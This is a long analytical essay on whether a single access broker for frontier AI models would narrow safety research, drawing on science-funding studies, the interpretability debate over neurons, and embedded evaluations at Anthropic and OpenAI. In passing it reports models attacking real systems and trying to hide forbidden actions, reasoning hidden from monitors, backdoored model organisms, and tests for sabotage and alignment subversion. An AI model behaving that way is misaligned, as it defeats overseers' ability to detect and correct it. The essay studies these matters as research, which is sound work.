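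A partial lottery makes this luck explicit. The funder accepts the strongest proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation does so when it can't otherwise separate applications of similar quality.

A lottery is a better remedy for random error in reviews than for a shared prejudice against novelty. Suppose a broker has 20 places and 100 proposals. It accepts the top ten, rejects the bottom 60 and draws ten from the 30 in between. A proposal ranked 35th has a one-in-three chance instead of none. The draw limits the influence of one reviewer's taste or friendships on proposals in the middle group. But if reviewers mark down an unusual proposal by even one or two points, it could easily fall into the bottom 60, where the lottery can't help it.

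A broker could also use a lottery to test whether its selection works. The winners and losers of the draw would differ only by chance, so the broker could compare their later research to learn what access had achieved. To learn whether its reviewers were right to reject the bottom 60, it would have to let a few of those proposals into the draw. Careless access to a frontier model could do harm, whereas a wasted grant costs only money, so the broker would need to remove unsafe proposals before drawing lots.

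### Researchers who stay away

A gatekeeper may also influence people who never apply. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found a related effect by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm identified 3,076 small subfields by collecting papers similar in content to each scientist's recent work. The team compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

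After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. For papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations, the increase was 38%. Most of it came from newcomers who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They studied the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas and on research from outside it.

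Few of the dead scientists had formal power. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders stayed away mainly because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure.

The scientists' associates may have controlled entry more directly. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, newcomers and other outsiders published 14% more after the scientist died if few of the scientist's co-authors had served on NIH panels, but there was no increase if more of them had served. This is some of the most direct evidence on gatekeeping, but it is only a correlation, because subfields with well-connected insiders may differ in other ways. The main result is stronger because the timing of a death, particularly a sudden one, is mostly unrelated to the state of a subfield.

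The deaths did not clearly make science as a whole more diverse. Newcomers published no more in total than before, so they must have worked less on other subjects. We don't know what they would otherwise have discovered in those subjects.

The effect could be weaker for an access broker, which can publish its criteria and change its reviewers. It could also be stronger, because someone who wants to study an unreleased model needs permission to start, while a biologist does not. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research needs scarce, expensive equipment, the effect of a leader's death will probably depend on who controls that equipment. If a broker did discourage people from applying, its acceptance rate would not show this and might even be high. Surveying researchers who had considered applying would be more informative.

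### Funding people for longer

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was very unlikely to work. They funded the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique.

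*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit. A typical NIH grant funds a specific project for three to five years. HHMI chooses people instead of projects, usually appoints them for five years, and lets them change direction. It also tolerates early failure. About 16% of its investigators lost their position at the first review, compared with 28% at the next.

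The team compared 69 HHMI investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 348 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on grants from elsewhere. It gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, then measured how each group's output changed. HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than this comparison predicted and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Their papers used newer keywords and overlapped less with their own earlier work.

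The comparison was observational, and HHMI's juries, which look for exceptional promise, may have recognised people who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than the others. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is perhaps too large to be true, and the approach is unlikely to work beyond a small elite. But the increase in failures is harder to explain by talent alone and suggests that these scientists did take more risks.

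An access broker could similarly admit researchers for several years and let them choose their own experiments. However, HHMI's advantage appeared only after four or five years, by which time any frontier model would be obsolete, so researchers would need access to new models as companies built them. The broker might also have to supervise researchers more closely than a medical funder would. Capecchi could ignore the reviewers because they didn't control how he spent the money day by day, whereas a company can record every prompt and block an experiment it hasn't approved. And if long-term access went to only a few dozen people, each might explore more widely while everyone else had fewer places to compete for.

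### Whether a second funder widens the choice

The HHMI study also provides indirect evidence on whether several funders support a wider range of research than one. HHMI investigators could still apply to the NIH, and did so about 60% as often as the prize winners. NIH panels gave their applications worse scores, even though their papers had more impact. One explanation is that the two funders valued different kinds of work, so scientists could use HHMI's support to pursue ideas the NIH would have rejected. Another is that HHMI investigators put less effort into applications they didn't depend on.

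The two funders were not fully independent. HHMI's juries regarded NIH grants as a sign that a scientist could manage a laboratory, so rejection by the NIH could have hurt a scientist's chances with HHMI too. However, the amount of NIH money scientists had received did not predict whom HHMI appointed. In AI safety, a second broker would likewise add little choice if it favoured researchers the first had already approved.

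The study compared scientists under different funding rules, not fields with different numbers of funders. A more direct test would follow similar fields as some gained a second funder and others received the same extra money from their existing one. If more funders produce more diversity, topics should spread out further in the fields that gained a second funder.

### Meta's election studies

These gatekeepers all controlled money or reputation, but Meta controlled access to its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram, when it worked with outside academics to study the platforms' influence on the 2020 US presidential election. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* describes how the team formed. The founders of Social Science One, an organisation that builds partnerships between companies and academics,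 recommended professors Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to Meta. Stroud and Tucker then invited fellow members of Social Science One to join the team, and nearly all accepted.

Meta did not pay the academics, and they had full intellectual independence, according to its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). They worked with Meta's own researchers, several of whom became co-authors. Columbia Journalism Review reports that, according to several participants and an outside observer, Meta supplied virtually all the data the academics requested and did not try to influence the research. The academics therefore had real freedom to choose their questions, but they could request only data they knew about, so Meta's staff could have affected that choice simply by knowing more about what data existed.

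The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, two years later than planned. The researchers blamed the delay partly on sorting the data and partly on the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which extended the project. In three of the papers, modest changes to what people saw did not significantly reduce political polarisation over about three months.

The observer was Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* quotes Wagner, who wrote in *Science* that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for future collaborations. Wagner wrote that the research was independent, "but it was independence by permission from Meta". People involved in the project largely agreed, and Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports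 that they saw great value in the access but warned against repeating the arrangement.

Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Just Security argued that this went much further than the studies did, and Tech Policy Press reported that the academics disagreed with Meta's interpretation. Changing a feed for three months can't show how years of using Facebook have affected a country.

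Later criticism concerned the emergency "break glass" measures Meta had taken during the election, some of which limited the spread of untrustworthy posts. If these measures made the ordinary feed less harmful than usual, the experiments may have compared their alternatives with an unrepresentative version of Facebook. An article in Tech Policy Press complained that the public knew very little about the measures and argued that Meta should not decide when and to whom it discloses them.

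This case resembles model access more closely than the grant studies do, because a company let outsiders examine a product whose reputation it had reason to protect. It is only one case, and it can't show which questions a different team would have asked. But it shows that a company can respect researchers' independence and still control who gets access and whether anyone gets it again. Social Science One's founders acted as informal brokers, and their recommendations led to a team drawn largely from their own network. A formal broker could invite applications from everyone, but its researchers would still need the companies' permission unless the companies agreed in advance to accept its choices.

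## Which AI safety questions are studied, and by whom

How narrow safety research looks depends on what a study counts as safety. Researchers have applied two definitions to leading companies, and under both, the companies publish little on some questions. It is harder to show that a lack of access to models or data causes outsiders to neglect those questions.

### Three maps with different borders

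Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical research on developing AI safely. They also considered how much incentive a company has to pursue each approach, since a gap is more likely to last if nobody at a company gains by filling it. Three areas stood out:

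- safety by design, which means building systems that are safe because of how they work, for instance with a formal proof that a system will behave in a certain way
- multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks that arise when AI systems interact
- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

The last of these gaps has at least partly closed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used several model organisms, including models with hidden backdoors, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme.

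Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, defined safety research more broadly, as any research that makes AI safer or more reliable, including research on systems already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as safety research and sorted them into eight categories. They split credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this count, safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

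These two maps are not independent, because Strauss and colleagues took some of the Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and Guest's dataset.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering, and they cite work on aviation, hospital care and driving as well as AI. Using this broad definition, they found a varied field, with much of the research addressing practical problems in current systems. They object to equating AI safety with the study of existential risk.

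A broader definition of AI safety will almost always make the field look more varied, but it can make a company look narrower. Suppose a company spreads 100 papers evenly over four technical topics. If the definition includes only those topics, the company covers the whole field. If it also includes four topics about deployed systems, the same papers cover only half the field.

Researchers can also put the same paper in different categories. Sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) are standard topics in alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Strauss and colleagues, however, used a keyword search that counts both as behavioural risks of deployed systems, an area they say companies neglect.

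### The gap in research on deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues found that company safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities do most of the work on ethics and bias. Only four of the papers they studied dealt with moderation and filtering, which many AI products rely on to block harmful content.

Their best-known figures are that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers concern high-risk uses or problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Both are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. Dividing the paper's counts for each topic by the total output of each group gives these approximate rates:

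| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behavioural risks | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising, hiring and similar uses | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The companies publish much less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance. In proportion to their output, they publish about twice as much as universities on accuracy, and the other differences are small. Some of the differences are based on very few papers, such as the companies' six on behavioural risks.

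These rates depend heavily on the choice of keywords. For medicine, the team searched titles and abstracts for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search would miss a paper about diagnosing patients that used none of these terms. The method would also count a paper on financial forecasting that never mentions a risk. The team classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. The table is therefore a better guide to the settings researchers write about than to the dangers they study.

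Research done before release is just as hard to separate from research done after it. The team had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and the models' estimates of the share that dealt substantively with deployed systems ranged from 15% to 35%.

The companies' influence is clearer. Their generative AI papers average 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers, though a few papers can dominate these figures. OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations excludes its paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 and would have raised the total by nearly three-quarters.

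Companies have probably done more research on deployed systems since March 2025, when the data end. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists interviews with nearly 81,000 users, published in March 2026, and a study of how independently AI agents work in practice. Anthropic's interpretability researchers now also investigate real incidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and models' attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

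Those incidents also weaken Strauss and colleagues' argument that the emphasis on alignment comes partly from a philosophy that puts "speculative future dangers" ahead of present harms. When a model attacks a real system, the alignment failure is itself a present harm, so alignment research does not necessarily distract from present harms.

### Whether missing data explains the gap

Companies can see how people use their models, what goes wrong, and how they trained the models to respond. Outside researchers mostly work with databases of reported incidents, public tests of models, and collections of chats that are old or heavily summarised. Strauss and colleagues argue that this difference in access keeps outsiders from studying deployed systems.

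The companies publish somewhat less on these topics than universities do, even though they have the data that university researchers lack, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publish detailed records, which could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and be used against them in court.

The companies may also have done the research without publishing it, and a count of papers would miss that work. The team saw some decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024. The decline was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which the team suggests may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

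Anthropic has published a dataset meant to support independent research on how people use Claude, which allows a better test of whether lack of access was the obstacle. If it was, outside papers on the use of Claude should increase by more than outside papers on the use of a rival model whose developer released no such data. If they don't, outsiders probably lacked money, time or interest as well.

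### Who pays for safety research

Funders can influence which topics researchers study, even when nobody needs permission to use a model. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, was for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. If a funder of that size loses interest in an approach, the people working on it may have few other places to apply for money.

How concentrated safety funding looks depends on whether companies' internal spending is included. As an invented example, suppose one foundation provides 60% of all donations for safety research and two others provide 20% each. The Herfindahl index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If four companies each spend as much on safety as the three foundations combined, the index for total spending is only about 0.18. But an independent researcher can't apply for most of the companies' internal budgets, so 0.44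 better describes that researcher's options.

The definition of safety also affects how dependent the field looks on its largest funder. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the study by Strauss and colleagues, but a list of funders concerned with catastrophic risk might well omit all three. That omission would make the field look more dependent than a broader list would.

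### Why interpretability researchers gave up on single neurons

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. For several years, much of it assumed that single neurons are the wrong unit to study. Researchers are now re-examining that assumption, which makes it a useful case for judging whether a safety field can settle on an approach too early.

The neurons in question are units in a language model's MLP layers, which sit between the layers that pass information from one word to another. Each neuron computes a single number from its input, the activation a. It then multiplies a fixed vector w by that number and adds the result to the model's internal state x:

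x → x + aw

Early work on image models found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. The most famous one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation was superposition. On this theory, a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons could, for example, store three concepts:

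| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for cats, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in the "cats" row and adds the products. It gets 1 for cats and −0.5 for cars or poetry, so it can identify cats by ignoring negative results. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But someone who looks only at neuron 1 will see it react to all three concepts and may conclude that it makes no sense.

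If networks work this way, researchers have to recover the patterns before they can study anything else. The usual tool became the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions dⱼ and rebuilds the first network's activations from a few of them at a time. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − Σ fⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

where x now stands for the activations, fⱼ is the strength of direction j and λ sets the penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers then interpret the directions, usually called features, in place of the neurons.

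Early measurements made this look sensible. Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). An Anthropic study of a small language model scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### How researchers reopened the question

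Some researchers never stopped studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. Roughly speaking, an explanation of what a model did needs no more neurons than it would need features.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, then challenged the original evidence. Much of it came from one image model, InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could understand. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If that is right, researchers mistook a defect in one design for a general property of neural networks.

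The circuit that introduced superposition to many researchers also came from this model. Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector that fed into neurons for dogs, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Counting poles separately is defensible because the two signs push the model in opposite directions. But it makes the result look better, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each. The estimate therefore doesn't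 mean that 90% of neurons have one job.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He treats this as one idea that developed offshoots, but a stricter reader might count two jobs. Cammarata accepts that such choices change the percentage and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", so it has a single, simple effect even though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.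 In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also addressed the objection that models spread each fact over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled the fact. In practical tests, neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They therefore look useful for safety work, though not clearly better than existing tools.

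Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious than Cammarata's essay and acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. That is a fairly easy test. For a neuron that fires only on text about Colorado, the description "places in America" would do well against random text but fail against passages about Utah.

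Both camps also have to worry that their methods would find plausible explanations even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can do this with networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Labeling neurons in an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B by the same procedure would be a good check on the 90% estimate. If many of those neurons also seemed to have one main job, the estimate would mean little.

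### What a result from one open model can hide

Researchers may have drawn the wrong conclusions from InceptionV1 because so many of them studied that one model. Some of the new evidence has the same weakness, since Tigges and colleagues took their detailed figures from one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they examined raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

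inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from a pseudonymous group, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. The last column below converts each family's overall rise into an approximate rise per doubling of model size, because the families cover different ranges:

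| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 18% |

Someone who had studied only Granite could easily have concluded that bigger models are not much harder to follow, while someone who had studied only Gemma would have concluded the opposite. Clean neurons may not be enough, because even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear job, nobody could read through them all to learn why a model chose one word.

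The result for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks and to one shared subnetwork that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left the shared subnetwork untouched and kept about 8% of the neurons in the others. With the shared subnetwork included, inneratom-ai puts the figure at about 18%.

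None of these studies shows whether the findings hold for the leading companies' closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with non-public architectures, but expects at least some to transfer. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size is not the obstacle.

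Researchers who worked on open models did not necessarily change their projects because they couldn't get access to closed ones. Shone and Dunlap also published results on open models, although Anthropic's own programme supported them. An open model lets anyone repeat an experiment, which is a good reason to choose one even for a researcher with other options. Researchers also rarely record in a finished paper what they first wanted to study.

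Asking researchers directly would be more informative. CSET surveyed AI researchers on whether they had dropped or changed projects because they lacked compute, data or people. A similar survey of safety researchers could cover which projects they gave up for lack of model access, what kind of access they needed and what they did instead. If most of them studied the same question on an open model, refusals of access would harm the field less than if they moved to a different question.

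### Whether interpretability settled too early

Much of the field switched from studying neurons to studying learned features, partly because of a handful of striking examples and some poor scores from 2023. This resembles Zollman's model, in which researchers share a few discouraging results and stop testing an option that might have been better. Interpretability also has no agreed test of a good explanation, and Lotfi and colleagues thought a single standard would be most harmful in that situation.

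But the move away from neurons may have been reasonable at the time. Researchers now have AI agents that can run thousands of experiments on individual neurons, which nobody had in 2023, and Cammarata believes that changes in architecture have made newer models easier to read. Had researchers kept studying neurons in those years, they might have learned little. To find out whether better tools or changes in the models made the difference, someone could apply today's methods to the small language model that scored so badly in 2023. If its neurons turn out to be readable, the early tools were inadequate. If not, models have changed, and the original judgement was probably right about the models of its day.

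The field did not converge completely. Tigges and colleagues cite work on neurons from almost every year since 2021, and inneratom-ai credits Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to what the model does. Because some researchers had kept working on neurons, others could return to them within a few years. This lock-in was much milder than that of the light-water reactor. It is unclear how much the field lost by focusing on sparse autoencoders, because that work also taught researchers about models and the dispute over neurons isn't settled.

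The largest company teams have moved away from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, though the neuron results seem to bring that goal closer. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. On 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their results, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed for full understanding, but it now gives priority to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

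Lindsey gives reasons for the change that don't depend on fashion, so two leading teams making similar changes about a year apart is not necessarily another case of researchers following one another. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real system. If these needs are urgent, it makes sense for several teams to work on them, even if fewer people then pursue a complete explanation of how networks work.

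The change also affects who can take part. Anyone with enough computing power could download Qwen or Gemma and test Goodfire's sparsity result within weeks, as inneratom-ai did. An outsider who doubts Anthropic's account of why a Claude model attacked a real system would need that model's internal activations, which only Anthropic can provide.

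## What the evidence implies for a single gatekeeper to frontier models

Each leading AI company is the only gatekeeper to its unreleased models, which include some of the strongest in existence. If Anthropic turns down an experiment on an internal version of Claude, no other company can offer a replacement. A common access broker could give researchers more ways to get access to these models. But it could also merge several gatekeepers into one, whose refusal would block access to every company's models.

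### Who chooses the outsiders and their questions

METR has unusually wide access for an outside evaluator. In October 2026, six of its employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where they use Anthropic's computers and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which is a broad enough remit for METR to choose much of what it investigates. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with the consultancy Accenture, whose evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*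 (2026).

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

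METR had weaker rights in an earlier review for Anthropic than in the one it published in November. For the earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. For the November one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

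Redactions also limit what other people can study next. A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in a METR report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the full version because the missing details might help competitors, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Other researchers also can't use the redacted data to study questions that METR didn't consider.

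OpenAI has given access to more organisations, on tighter terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

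OpenAI had already tried to influence the agenda. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

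Most academics have no colleagues inside a company, so they apply to access programmes, which the companies often run. Some outside testers have had more freedom to choose their methods. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods to early versions of a model.

Government institutes can set their own questions. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they found no confirmed sabotage. But one of the four models was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute could hardly have tested without Anthropic's help.

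Outsiders have recently gained more say over what they publish than over who gets access. The companies still choose most of the people who get it, and they can end an arrangement if they dislike the results.

### Proposals for a common broker

The existing proposals do not call for a single gatekeeper. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggested a multi-stakeholder body, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed trusted reviewers, but neither would necessarily be the only way to get access to a model.

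More recent proposals mainly concern funding. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

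An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid questions the company dislikes, which is the case for pooled funding. But whoever runs the pool decides which evaluators to pay. If companies then admit only those evaluators, the pool's operator also ends up deciding who gets access, even if nobody intended that.

A common body would have practical advantages too. It could check a researcher's identity and security once for all the companies, and a small university could apply to it without negotiating with each company's lawyers. It could also make results easier to compare. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, complained that evaluators' inconsistent methods make comparison difficult.

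### The argument against a single gatekeeper

The argument has four premises:

1. The broker will sometimes refuse questions that are worth asking.
2. It will refuse the same kinds of question repeatedly.
3. Researchers it refuses have no other way to study those questions.
4. Other brokers would have admitted some of them.

If all four are true, a field with one broker will lose lines of research that it would have kept with several. If any is false, the loss will be much smaller. For example, a broker that made only random mistakes would reject some good proposals on every topic but would not exclude any topic.

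### How well experts judge safety proposals

Experts often disagree about which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from 93 that people had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores.

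Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After the discussions, agreement across all judgements was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with those choices 77% of the time. That figure applies to clear cases, and an access broker would also have to decide many that are less clear.

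Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A rough conversion is possible if one proposal in each pair really is better, both researchers pick it with the same probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)²

which gives

a = ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

Agreement of 53% corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%. If the researchers share some prejudices, those will also make them agree, so their true accuracy will be lower.

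A careful broker should do better than the researchers in *TASTE*, who had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the paper on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion. The researchers also scored some proposals outside their own specialities.

On the other hand, the proposals were all fairly conventional. Claude started with proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which dealt with control, model organisms and the oversight of very capable models. TASTE therefore shows that experts' preferences are erratic within popular areas, but it does not show how experts would treat a question from outside those areas. The medical experiments suggest that reviewers would mark down a very unusual question.

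A broker with thousands of applications might want a language model to screen them. Baig and colleagues tested models on 92 pairs of proposals, and the best, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both ranked among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell which models judge better.

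A model's decisions can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' assessments of research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B correctly classified every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it correctly classified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. A change of prompt could therefore take an automated broker from admitting nearly every proposal to rejecting about a quarter of the sound ones.

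### Which mistakes would repeat

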